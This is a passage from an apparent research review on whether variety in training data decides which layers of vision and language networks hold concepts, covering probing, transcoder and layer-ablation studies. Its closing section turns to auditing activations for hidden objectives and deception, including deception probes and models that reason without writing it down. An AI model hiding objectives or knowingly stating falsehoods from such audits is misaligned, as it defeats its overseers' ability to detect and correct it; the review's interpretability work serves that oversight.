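The two studies had different results on what the late layers learn. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. Replacing the late layers, or tunnel, from the first stage with those from the second left accuracy on the first task at about 92 percent, which suggests that the tunnel's compression is not specific to particular classes. When Harun and colleagues made the same swap in a ResNet-18 trained on two sets of 50 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 64.0 to 37.6 percent. Late layers may learn more about particular classes when the training data has more classes, although the two experiments also used different designs.

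Of eight widely used networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, only the two ResNet-50s had a tunnel, and it was weak. An intermediate layer can still do better than the last on damaged images of familiar classes, as in the previous section, and the size of the advantage depends on the network's design. On CIFAR-10 images with noise and similar damage, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, found that the best intermediate layer beat the last by 6.3 percentage points in a ResNet and 1.3 points in a vision transformer.

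### Larger collections and vision transformers

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared large vision transformers trained on ImageNet with ones trained on JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million images. They fitted probes for the ImageNet classes at each layer, using ten images per class. In the middle layers, probe accuracy was about 30 percentage points higher for the JFT-trained networks, even though the ImageNet-trained networks had trained on those classes.

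The larger collection therefore made object classes readable at an earlier layer. This is compatible with Harun and colleagues' later peaks, because a probe can pass a given accuracy at an earlier layer and still reach its maximum near the last one. The layer reported as holding a concept could thus move in either direction, depending on whether a researcher records the first layer to pass that accuracy or the layer with the highest accuracy.

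Raghu and colleagues also trained models on subsets of JFT-300M and compared each layer's activations with those of a model trained on the full collection. With 3 percent of the images, the lower layers were very similar to those of the full model, while the higher layers needed much more data. Three percent of JFT-300M is about nine million images, several times as many as ImageNet has. When trained on ImageNet alone, the largest transformers did not learn to combine information from neighbouring patches in their early layers, which convolutional networks do by design. Too little data can therefore affect the early layers as well.

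JFT-300M differs from ImageNet in both size and content, so these results can't separate the number of images from their variety.

### New combinations and new styles

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) did separate them in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*. They took two concepts, such as colour and shape, with *n* possible values each, and trained ResNet-50 on images in which each value appeared in only *k* combinations. With four colours, four shapes and *k* = 2, the training images cover 8 of the 16 possible pairs, and the network is tested on identifying both the colour and the shape in the other eight.

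Quadrupling the number of images without adding combinations barely helped, and accuracy on new pairs stayed 60 to 80 percentage points below accuracy on familiar ones. Adding combinations did help. To see why, Uselis and colleagues measured how nearly the activations *f*(*x*) for an image equal a colour vector *u* plus a shape vector *v*:

*R*² = 1 − Σ‖*f*(*x*) − (*u* + *v*)‖² / Σ‖*f*(*x*) − *f̄*‖²,

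where *f̄* is the average over all images. A value of 1 means that colour contributes the same vector whatever the shape. This is close to a perfect abstraction score in the theory of Yang and colleagues.

With fewer than about 10 percent of the combinations, probes recovered the concepts with less than 80 percent accuracy, and the network did no better than chance on new pairs. With 25 to 75 percent, probes recovered both concepts perfectly, but accuracy on new pairs was only 60 to 80 percent. With more than 75 percent, *R*² exceeded 0.8, and accuracy on new pairs passed 90 percent for most datasets.

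This is good evidence for the existence claim if "clean" means that a concept has the same representation in every context. Probe accuracy reached its ceiling long before the representation became that consistent. The kind of variation matters here, because raising *k* added new pairings of colours and shapes without adding new colours or shapes. Uselis and colleagues compared training sets, not layers, so their experiment doesn't show whether more pairings change the depth at which the consistent representation forms.

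Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, did look inside the network. They trained versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, on different mixtures of domains (kinds of image, such as photographs and sketches) and controlled which objects appeared in each. The models needed to train on a variety of domains, both to recognise objects in an entirely new domain and to recognise objects in a domain where they had seen only other objects.

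When this succeeded, the model already represented the domains in a shared way in its intermediate layers. The domain is irrelevant when a model has to name a dog in either a photograph or a sketch, and the finding suggests that the model has to disregard it well before the output. The depth at which the domains merge is therefore a promising measure. If adding domains while keeping the objects the same moved that point towards the input, that would be evidence that variety in style affects where a network forms its concept of a dog.

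## Does variety in training text change where language models hold concepts?

In experiments that changed the training text, variety affected whether a language model could use a fact it had memorised, whether it developed a direction for true and false statements, and how early in a passage a fact became readable. There is much less evidence that variety moves a concept to another layer. When researchers changed the mix of languages in the training text, the features the languages shared stayed in the middle layers.

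### What can vary in a text

Suppose a training set contains many sentences about when a bridge opened. They could differ in

- wording ("opened in 1932" or "has carried traffic since 1932");
- sentence structure and order (the date could come first or last);
- language;
- topic (some sentences might be about the bridge's cost instead);
- speaker (an engineer's report or a tourist's blog);
- truthfulness (some might give the wrong year).

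This order runs roughly from low to high, but it is even looser than the ranking for images. Translating a sentence replaces almost every word but keeps the meaning, while changing one digit can make a true sentence false.

Task-relevant and nuisance variation are also harder to separate in text. An image classifier can ignore wallpaper at every step, but a language model has to predict each next word, and in a French text that word should be French. Almost any difference between two texts changes the correct output somewhere. Wording is a nuisance only relative to a particular question, such as what year the bridge opened.

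### Grammar before meaning in BERT

The best-known finding about layers in language models comes from BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words in English text. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, tested where a 24-layer BERT represents eight kinds of linguistic information. They left BERT's weights fixed and gave each probe a weighted mixture of all the layers. Training the probe also set the weights *s*(*k*), which add up to 1, so the average layer it relied on is

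Σ *k* · *s*(*k*).

For example, if a probe puts weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on layers 10, 12 and 14, the weighted average is 12.2. The second measure is how much the score improved with each added layer, using a series of trained probes that could each use one more layer than the last.

Both measures gave broadly the same order: parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Information about grammar was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread over most of the network.

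The two measures pointed to different layers. For many tasks, the largest improvements came in layers 1 to 7, but the probes put most of their weight on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to shortcuts that solve easy examples in the early layers. A 12-layer BERT handled the tasks in the same order and at about the same relative depths, so the layer numbers depended on how many layers the network had.

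The order is also an average over many sentences, and individual sentences can differ. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. At later layers, they identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked", and then changed its label to an organisation (the team). In this example, the probes identified Toronto's role in the sentence before they settled the simpler question of what type of name it was.

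Later work looked for other explanations of the order. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021) covers factors that can affect which processing appears to come first. Distance between words is a likely factor. A word's neighbours usually show its part of speech, but a pronoun may refer to someone named two sentences earlier. A probe for coreference might peak in a later layer because its test examples require information from further away, and a test set with closer pairs might give an earlier peak. Amnesic probing raised a separate doubt by finding that a probe's accuracy on BERT did not show how much BERT used the property.

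The order still looks sound as a broad tendency. Transformers trained on artificial grammars also represented low levels before high ones. But the evidence doesn't support assigning each kind of information its own layer. It also doesn't bear directly on the claim that the level at which training data varies determines which layer holds a concept, because Tenney and colleagues did not change the training text.

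### Biographies of 100,000 invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li varied the training text. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and city of work. A program wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. In the basic version, each person had one biography, and the six facts always came in the same order.

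They trained a 12-layer transformer on the biographies, then on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?". They tested it on the same questions about the other half. Its training data had included those people's biographies but no questions about them.

When trained on one biography per person, the network predicted the first part of each fact in those biographies correctly more than 99 percent of the time, but it answered only 9.7 percent of the test questions correctly. Most of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name in the biographies. When trained on five reworded and reordered biographies per person, it answered 96.6 percent of the questions correctly.

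This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of variety, because all versions had the same number of training steps. Based on the published settings, the network trained on text about each person roughly 540 times. In the basic version this was the same text every time, while in the version with five biographies per person, each biography appeared about 108 times.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained nearly linear probes on the last layer at several points in a biography to find out where the facts became available. The earliest point was just before the first of the six facts, after little more than the person's name. The table shows how often a probe could identify the employer at that point and the share of questions the network answered correctly.

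| Biographies per person | Questions answered (%) | Employer identified before any fact appears (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One, facts in the standard order | 9.7 | about 2 |
| One, facts in random order | 4.4 | 21.4 |
| Five wordings, standard order | 41 | 5.5 |
| One wording, five random orders | 70 | 97.0 |
| Five wordings, random orders | **96.6** | **99.9** |

The third and fourth rows compare two kinds of variation, with the same number of biographies and about the same amount of reading. Reordering the sentences helped much more than rewording them. In the standard order, the employer always follows four other facts, so the network can learn that a person with a certain birth date and university works at Meta, without having to link the employer to the name. Random order removes this shortcut because the employer sometimes comes first. It also inflates the 21.4 percent figure, because about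 one biography in six is about to give the employer at that point. For birth city, which normally came second, the difference was smaller, with 58.0 percent for five orders and 44.6 percent for five wordings.

The result therefore depended on the kind of variety, in particular on whether it forced the network to predict a fact from the name. Repeating the name had a similar effect. When every sentence used the person's full name instead of a pronoun, five wordings in the standard order were enough for probes to identify the employer 98.1 percent of the time, up from 5.5 percent.

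Varied text about some people also improved the network's answers about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, and trained the network on questions about this new group only. Accuracy on the original group, who still had one biography each in random order, rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent. Counting the versions of one fact can therefore underestimate how much a network benefits from variety elsewhere in its training text.

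These results support a version of the existence claim, in which variety determines whether a network links a fact to a name in a form that a simple probe can read. They don't test the location claim, because Allen-Zhu and Li probed only the last layer. A transformer runs every word through all of its layers, so a fact could become readable at an earlier position in the text, in an earlier layer, or both. With more variety, the employer became readable at an earlier position. Probing all 12 layers at the name would show whether five biographies also make the employer readable in an earlier layer than two do.

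### How often a fact appears

In ordinary text, a fact that appears more often usually appears in more wordings too. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied frequency in models whose training text is public. They took relations such as "country to capital city" and tested whether one linear formula could replace the network's own computation for every pair. If *s* is the activations for "France" in a middle layer and *o* is the final activations that produce "Paris", the formula is

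*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*,

with the same *W* and *b* for all countries. The main test was whether the formula could be used to edit an answer, for instance by changing the activations for Miles Davis so that the model named the guitar as his instrument instead of the trumpet.

Merullo and colleagues counted how often the two halves of each fact occurred together in the training text. This count had a correlation of 0.82 with the success of the edits, compared with 0.66 for how often the first half occurred and 0.59 for the second. Edits worked more than 90 percent of the time, on average, once the pairs in a relation had occurred together often enough:

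| Model | Parameters | Average joint occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | about 4,000 |

Whether a relation reached this number early or late in training made little difference in the OLMo models. A model could also answer correctly without such a formula. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84 percent of the time, but edits worked only 44 percent of the time. A star and its constellation had occurred together only about 21 times on average.

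Merullo and colleagues did not retrain any model with different frequencies, so these are correlations. They suspected that the way a text presents a fact matters little. The biographies are evidence against this, at least for extracting facts. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a larger network on each person's only biography 1,350 times, more than OLMo-7B's threshold, and it still failed to answer questions about people outside the half used for practice. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because a linear formula for a relation is a different measure from answering questions. But the comparison still suggests that frequency in web text partly reflects variety, since a fact that occurs 1,000 times is unlikely to appear in the same paragraph each time.

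Neither study shows that frequency or variety affects the layer. Merullo and colleagues tried several layers for the formula and used the one where edits worked best, but they did not test whether that layer was earlier for common facts.

### When truth varies

Many language models have a direction in their activations that separates true statements from false ones across a range of subjects. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) proposed that this direction forms because false statements tend to occur together. For example, a speaker who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely to say that the Earth is flat. They found that, in a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both marked as definitely false about twice as often as chance would predict.

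They tested the idea on small transformers with invented facts. Every training example contained two statements, each linking a subject to an attribute. With probability ρ both statements were correct, and otherwise both attributes were random. A network that recognises the first statement as false knows not to trust its memory for the second. When there are many possible attributes, this knowledge reduces the average prediction error by

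*H*(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. That is 1 bit when half of the examples are true, 0.08 when 99 percent are true, 0.01 when 99.9 percent are true, and nothing when all of them are.

When 99 percent of the training examples were true, a one-layer network memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches but began to separate true from false only after about 7,500. With 99.9 percent, the separation took longer to appear, and with 100 percent it never did. This is unusually clear evidence for the existence claim, because the direction formed only when some examples were false, and one in a thousand was enough.

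A simplified version of the network, which had to give equal attention to every earlier word, developed the direction even when all the training examples were true. The network compares the attribute it memorized with the one in the text. When they match, the two signals largely cancel, leaving smaller activations than when they differ. The step that rescales the activations then turns this difference in size into a difference in direction. A network that could choose where to direct its attention needed some false examples to keep making this comparison. Without them, it learned to ignore the first statement, because a statement that is always true doesn't help predict whether the next one is true.

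Ravfogel and colleagues did not report whether the share of true text changed which layer encoded truth. Their three-layer networks show that chance can affect how information about truth moves through a network. In four of five runs, the network detected truth at the first attribute and copied the result to the second subject in a later layer. In other runs, the second subject drew on the first statement directly, as in a one-layer network. The training text had the same structure each time and only the random starting point differed, so comparing two training sets would require several runs of each.

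In Llama3-8B, an ordinary language model, a linear probe separated true from false statements best at layer 11. Adding the truth direction at that layer tended to make correct answers more likely, even after misleading sentences. But the probes were more than 95 percent accurate at every middle and late layer, so the exact position of the peak means little.

### Random and expert games of Othello

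In text that records a board game, the hidden facts are known exactly. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board and flipping each other's. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes transformers that learned to predict the next move from only the list of earlier moves, such as "E3, D3". They developed a representation of which squares held which discs, and changing that representation changed their predictions.

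One version of the network was trained on computer-generated games and the other on championship games. The generated games consist of legal moves made without strategy. They vary in board position, and predicting a legal move requires knowing the position. In championship games, players also choose moves for a reason, so their plans matter for prediction too. Maps of which squares influenced each prediction were very different for the two networks.

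Comparing networks trained on championship Othello games with networks trained on generated ones seems to be the test that the location claim needs, but the two collections differ in size. The versions used in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) contain 132,588 championship games and 23,796,010 generated ones, about 180 times as many. A difference between the networks, including one in the layer where the board is most readable, could therefore come from the amount of training data. Using only 132,588 generated games for training would remove this problem.

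The network's depth can also affect which layer has the highest probe accuracy. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) used more than 20 million simulated games and networks of different sizes. Linear probes for the board were more accurate in deep layers than in shallow ones, and accuracy at the first layer was similar whether the network had one, four or eight layers. A given layer seemed to represent the board equally well regardless of how many layers followed it, so with the same games, the most accurate layer will tend to have a higher number in a deeper network.

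### Changing the mix of languages

The most direct evidence about layers comes from *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* by Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025). They trained four 12-layer transformers on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the text, and the other languages shared the rest equally. They trained a fifth network on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English. All five networks split words into fragments the same way, so that step could not explain differences between them.

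To find features, Harrasse and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates part of each layer's computation. They then measured how evenly each feature's activity was divided among the five languages:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p* / log 5,

where *p* is the share of the feature's activity that occurs in each language. A feature that responds only to Arabic scores 0, and one that responds equally to all five languages scores 1. A feature that responds equally to English and French but to no other language scores 0.43.

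In all the 12-layer networks, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The late fall may occur because the language of the input is irrelevant to inferring that autumn follows summer, but matters again for producing the next word. In the network trained without English, the score peaked at layers 5 and 6, and the curve had the same shape as in a network trained with English. Smaller networks with four layers showed no such rise and fall, even though they were trained on the same range of language mixtures.

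Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the shared middle layers are a property of the architecture. Their results count against the claim that variation in training data determines where concepts are held, at least for this kind of variation, because large changes in the language mixture left the overall pattern in place while a change in network depth removed it. However, they gave a numerical peak only for the network trained without English, so the peak could have shifted by one layer between the other mixtures. Every network also trained on at least four languages, so the experiment changed the balance between languages but included no network trained on only one.

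The balance did affect which features the networks used. Given the Arabic version of "The opposite of 'men' is", the network trained on 90 percent English did not activate a group of features for men and women that was active in most other languages. The group was active in Arabic when English made up 50 percent or less of the training text, and adding it to the 90 percent English network produced the right answer. This result fits the existence claim, but the evidence comes from a few prompts and from groups of features that the researchers assembled by hand.

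They also report that the overlap between other languages' features and English's rose from about 77 to 84 percent as English's share grew. This figure is hard to interpret because they assign a feature to a language if at least half of the passages that activate it are in that language, so a feature could belong to two languages only in an exact tie.

More recent measurements appear to show a larger effect of training text. *Neither Here Nor There* (2026) compares multilingual models with versions adapted to code-mixed text, in this case a mix of Hindi and English. One test matched English sentences with their code-mixed equivalents using the activations of a single layer. A multilingual version of BERT was 50 to 60 percent accurate at every layer. An adapted version reached 100 percent at layer 6, compared with 76 percent at layer 5 and 72 percent at layer 7.

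Adaptation to code-mixed text can't fully explain this peak, because XLM-R, a multilingual model without the adaptation, also scored 100 percent at layer 6 and nearly 100 percent at layer 2. The test compared activations by their dot product, which depends on their size as well as their direction, so a jump at one layer may partly reflect larger activations there. Adaptation also adds training, so a fair test would give the original model the same amount of extra training on text that keeps the two languages separate.

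## How much do architecture, task and objective decide the layer?

The main alternative to the location claim is that a network's depth, architecture and training objective decide which layer holds a concept, while variety in the data decides only whether the concept forms at all. On this account, a network can't represent a concept until it has done enough computation to derive it, and the concept fades once it is no longer needed to compute the output. There is fairly good evidence that depth and objective matter, but much less that variety has no effect on the layer, because most of the relevant studies compared models trained on similarly varied data.

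### Computation and need

In the photographs of flats, a network has to locate the door and the furniture before it can tell whether something blocks the doorway. If locating them takes three layers and comparing their positions takes one, "blocked doorway" can't be readable before layer 4, whether the company photographed many layouts or many kinds of furniture. After layer 4, a network that only answers yes or no no longer needs the table's exact position, so later layers can discard it. If the network also had to report which piece of furniture to move, the position would have to stay available until the output. The layer where the table's position is most readable could therefore differ between the two tasks, even with the same photographs.

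The account leaves open what happens when a network has more layers than it needs. Each step might stay at the same layer number, with the extra layers adding little, or the network might spread the same steps over all its layers. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) makes a related distinction between layers that build increasingly abstract representations and layers that make small refinements along a smooth path. In a network with layers of the second kind, a concept would become readable gradually and might have no clear first layer.

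### Similar stages in different language models

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, studied language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families, with 12 to 48 layers. They removed one layer at a time or swapped two neighbouring layers, then compared the predictions with the original model's on a million words and word fragments. Removing the first layer was catastrophic, but overall the models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original accuracy. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than removing one, so the exact order of the middle layers seems to matter little.

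Based on these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose four stages:

1. The first layers combine word fragments into words and names.
2. Until about halfway, layers build features from the context.
3. From about halfway, layers turn these features into candidates for the next word.
4. The last layers remove features that no longer help and adjust the model's confidence.

Part of the evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to see what the model would predict there. In the second stage, these predictions moved little closer to the model's final prediction. Units that make particular words more likely appeared around the midpoint of the model and were most common about 85 percent of the way through. Units that make words less likely were most common in the last few layers.

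This sequence fits the computation-and-need account well, since features form while the model processes the context and fade when it has to choose a word. But much of Lad and colleagues' evidence for the second stage, including the rise in probe accuracy, comes from earlier studies, and they describe the boundaries between stages as fuzzy.

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared the layers of 24 models from five developers, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran the same 2,048 web texts through every model. For each text *x* and layer *f*, they found the set *U*(*x*, *f*) of the ten other texts with the most similar activations. The similarity of layer *f* in one model and layer *g* in another is the average share of these neighbours that the two layers have in common:

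*M*(*f*, *g*) = (1 / 10*N*) Σ |*U*(*x*, *f*) ∩ *U*(*x*, *g*)|,

where *N* is the number of texts. If the neighbours were random, the share would be about 0.5 percent.

In every pair of models, layers at corresponding depths were more similar on average than other layers. For one text about ice climbing, for example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten neighbours, and layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six. Layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none.

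The layers correspond only approximately. Layer 10 of Llama's 32 is 31 percent of the way through the network, while layer 20 of Gemma's 42 is 48 percent. When Wolfram and Schein compared an 80-layer model with a 32-layer one, the early layers matched by number almost one to one, but many middle layers of the larger model corresponded to only a few in the smaller. They suggest that a model of any size needs similar steps to parse its input, but a small model can compress the more abstract work that follows. If so, both possibilities for a deeper network are partly right, because early steps keep their layer numbers and later ones spread out.

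The measure compares whole layers and doesn't identify which concepts make them similar. Many of the neighbours at layer 10 simply ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. The pattern also depends on the test texts. When these were random strings of characters, the most similar layers were no longer at corresponding depths.

### How different was the training data?

A defender of the location claim can reply that these comparisons barely change the data. Large text collections all vary in wording, topic and style, so if the location claim is true, models trained on them should also hold concepts at similar depths. Wolfram and Schein did not control what their models had trained on, so their results can't rule this out.

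The Phi models are a partial exception, because Microsoft trained them largely on textbook-style text. Lad and colleagues found similar stages in these models, although the units that raise or lower the probability of particular words were at least three times as common as in GPT-2 and Pythia. This is consistent with training data affecting how strongly a network represents something but not where, though the models also differ in design.

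*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports that in models trained on protein sequences, as in language models, a subset of layers does most of the useful computation and the others mainly make small refinements. Proteins have no wording, topics or speakers, so similar variety in the training data probably doesn't explain the resemblance. However, the exact division of computation between layers differed across model families and types of data. The finding also concerns where a model does useful computation, which may not be where a particular concept peaks.

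### Middle-layer peaks and the training objective

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested how useful each layer's activations are as a summary of a text on 32 tasks, such as classifying texts or grouping similar ones. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which uses a running memory instead of attention. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last, with average gains of 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes similar peaks in other models. In multilingual models, for example, the activations for different languages became more similar until about three-quarters of the way through, then less similar.

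To find out whether text causes this pattern, Skean and colleagues probed five vision transformers for ImageNet classes. In four of them, one trained with labels and three without, accuracy rose until the last layer. The fifth, AIM, was trained to predict the next patch of an image from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word, and its accuracy peaked in intermediate layers. They concluded that the training objective, rather than the kind of data, mainly causes the middle-layer peak.

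This fits the computation-and-need account well, because a network that has to produce a specific word or patch can use its last layers to turn a general description into that output. But the comparison is not clean, because the five models did not all train on the same images. Predicting the next item also can't be the whole explanation, since BERT, which fills in hidden words, did best before its last layer too. MAE, one of the four vision models, fills in hidden patches, yet its accuracy rose to the end. This may be because MAE produces the missing pixels with a separate module that researchers remove after training, so the network they probe no longer includes the layers most specialised for the output.

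Skean and colleagues also measured how widely a text's activations spread over different directions. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the activations' total squared length along the *i*-th main direction, the measure is

−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

which is low when a few directions dominate. In Pythia it dropped sharply in the middle layers, while in Mamba it changed much less with depth. Both models trained on the same text collection, the Pile, to predict the next word, so the architecture is the most likely reason for the difference.

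Further training can change the late layers while leaving the earlier ones mostly unchanged. Wolfram and Schein compared Gemma-2-9B before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions. On web text, the two versions matched at every depth. On prompts containing instructions, they matched well in the early layers but much less well in the late ones. Instruction tuning changes both the training text and what the model has to produce, so either change could explain this result.

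### What deeper models do with their extra layers

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found little sign that deeper models use their additional layers for new kinds of computation, which might have let those layers hold concepts that a shallower model lacks. They trained linear maps to predict the activations of each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, so the best match for layer 14 of the smaller model would be around layer 24 of the larger one. The models belong to the same series, so a difference in the variety of their training text is an unlikely cause of this ten-layer shift. The result contradicts the claim that a concept stays at the same layer number across models, but is consistent with it staying at the same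 relative depth.

They also skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what later layers computed, including for words further on in the text. Skipping one in the second half affected the prediction of the current word but had hardly any effect on later words. So the second half seems mainly to refine a prediction from information that is already present.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for where this change occurs in Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. A layer erases information if its output points away from what is already in the residual stream, and strengthens it if the output points the same way. The table shows how far through each instruction-tuned model the layers switched from mostly erasing to mostly strengthening.

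| Parameters | Layers | Everyday situations (%) | School maths (%) | Competition maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 61 | 75 | 71 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 64 | 75 | 68 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 58 | 69 | 65 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 69 | 73 | 69 |

The switch stayed at a similar relative depth as the number of layers more than doubled. It also moved little after further training on long worked solutions. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. For instance, the switch in one 7-billion-parameter maths model came at 43 percent depth for school maths and 61 percent for the other two tasks.

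The switch did not occur in a later layer for competition problems than for school maths. Csordás and colleagues likewise found that questions requiring more steps of reasoning did not make Llama use deeper layers. These findings fit poorly with the computation-and-need account, which suggests that a result needing more steps should appear later. One possible explanation is that a trained model runs much the same sequence of operations on every input, so the layer depends on the computation it learned in training rather than on the difficulty of a particular question.

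The training objective can change how many layers a network uses. Csordás and colleagues trained some small transformers to predict both the question and the answer in maths problems, and others to predict only the answer. In the examples they examined, the answer-only networks used more of their layers to process the answer. On problems longer than those in training, these networks were 48 percent accurate, compared with 41 percent for the others. The problems were the same, so the objective must account for the difference in depth. However, the test measured through how many layers information from each word continued to affect the answer, not where any concept was most readable.

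*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) also reports that the result depends on training. It examined GPT-2 and Pythia models after further training on a relational reasoning task. Models whose training had to preserve general language ability did not reach plausible answers in earlier layers on easier problems. Models trained with fewer constraints did, and they used more layers overall to combine information.

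### Which available features survive

Variety doesn't fully determine which features form, either. Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet on images where colour and shape always varied together, so either was enough to predict the label. After training, a probe could recover colour almost perfectly but shape much less well, and in some layers shape was harder to recover than before training. When shape and texture varied together instead, the probe recovered shape better. In both cases, the property that was easier to recover after training had also been easier to recover from the network's random starting weights.

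A network can even prefer an easier feature to a more reliable one. In another experiment, a small network could predict the label from an easy feature, which needed one linear step, or from a hard one, which required combining several inputs. The network preferred the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80 percent of the time and the hard one matched 90 percent of the time. The hard feature was reliably recoverable only when the network relied on it. A network can therefore fail to form a concept that varies, matters to the task and is the best available clue.

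A network may also represent a concept weakly even though it computes the concept perfectly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry. The hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. For each feature *f*, they calculated the share of the variation in a layer's activations *h* that it explains:

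*R*² = 1 − Σ‖*h*(*x*) − *Wf*(*x*)‖² / Σ‖*h*(*x*)‖²,

where *h* is measured from its average and *W* is the best linear prediction of the activations from the feature. The networks reported both features perfectly on new inputs, but the easy one explained far more of the variation in the last hidden layer.

Learning order explained part of the gap between the easy and hard features. The gap narrowed when the networks learned the hard feature first, although the easy feature still dominated. It disappeared only when Lampinen and colleagues also counted every pattern of the four entries that make up the hard feature. A network can represent a hard feature through many combinations of its parts, so measuring only the finished feature underestimates how much of the layer represents it.

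How often a feature occurred also mattered. Features present in 10 percent of the examples explained less of the variation than equally difficult features present in 50 percent. A feature present half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, and one present a tenth of the time has 0.47 bits. The comparison therefore changes how much a concept varies while holding its level of abstraction constant. Less variation produced a weaker representation without making the network less accurate, which fits a graded version of the existence claim.

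Architecture could change which feature was strongest. When Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to report colour, texture and shape, colour dominated the last pooling layer of ordinary convolutional networks, while shape dominated in ResNets, which have some connections that skip layers. The strongest feature could also differ between layers of the same network. In transformers that answered questions about strings of nested brackets, nesting depth was strongest at the end of the part that reads the input, but the type of the first bracket was strongest just before the output.

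These biases complicate any search for the layer that holds a concept. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two main directions of a layer's activations, the network's accuracy stayed perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one. A researcher who looked only at those directions would conclude that the layer didn't hold the hard feature. Changing the variety of the training data can also change which concepts are rare or learned late, so a concept may seem to leave a layer when its representation there has only become weaker.

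### Where the two accounts disagree

The order in which concepts appear across layers could depend on the number of steps each concept requires or on the levels at which the data varies. Both accounts can explain why low-level concepts usually appear before high-level ones, including in networks trained on artificial data with known levels. Both can also explain why large language models hold similar information at similar relative depths, since the models are trained with similar objectives on similarly varied text.

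Changing a network's architecture or objective can change how many layers it uses for a task, even when the training data stays the same. The CoinRun agent's object features were in one layer of a network with five convolutional layers but in several layers of a network with twelve. The transformers trained on maths problems used more of their layers when only the objective changed. Variety in the data therefore can't be the only thing that determines the layer, though it may be one influence among several.

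Changing the data while keeping the network and task the same gives mixed results. In the multilingual transformers, shared features stayed in the middle layers when the balance of languages changed, as the computation-and-need account predicts. But adding cropped and flipped images moved ResNet-34's best layer for unfamiliar classes eight layers later. The account could explain this shift if recognising an object from part of its outline requires more computation, or if the network has to keep more detail for longer. Nobody predicted the shift on those grounds, though, and if any shift can count as a change in computation or need, the account rules nothing out. The shift doesn't establish the location claim either, since adding classes instead had a similar effect.

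## Which layers should an auditor examine?

An audit of activations checks whether a model represents something its output does not show, such as a hidden objective or the knowledge that a statement it just made is false. Nobody can yet predict the right layer for this from a large language model's training data, so researchers start near the middle of the network, compare several layers, or combine them all. In one large test of deception probes, the choice among middle and later layers mattered far less than the instructions in the probe's training examples.

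Such audits are becoming more important because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this trend as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on near-term safety work. When a model does something unwanted, investigators also want to know what it represented at the time, and its written reasoning may not contain the answer.

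### What the diversity hypothesis would recommend

If variation in the training data determined both whether a network forms a concept and which layer holds it, an auditor could identify the level at which the examples varied and examine the layer that works at that level. An auditor of the furnished-flats network would start with the layer that handles arrangements of objects, and would not expect to find clean features for kinds of chair.

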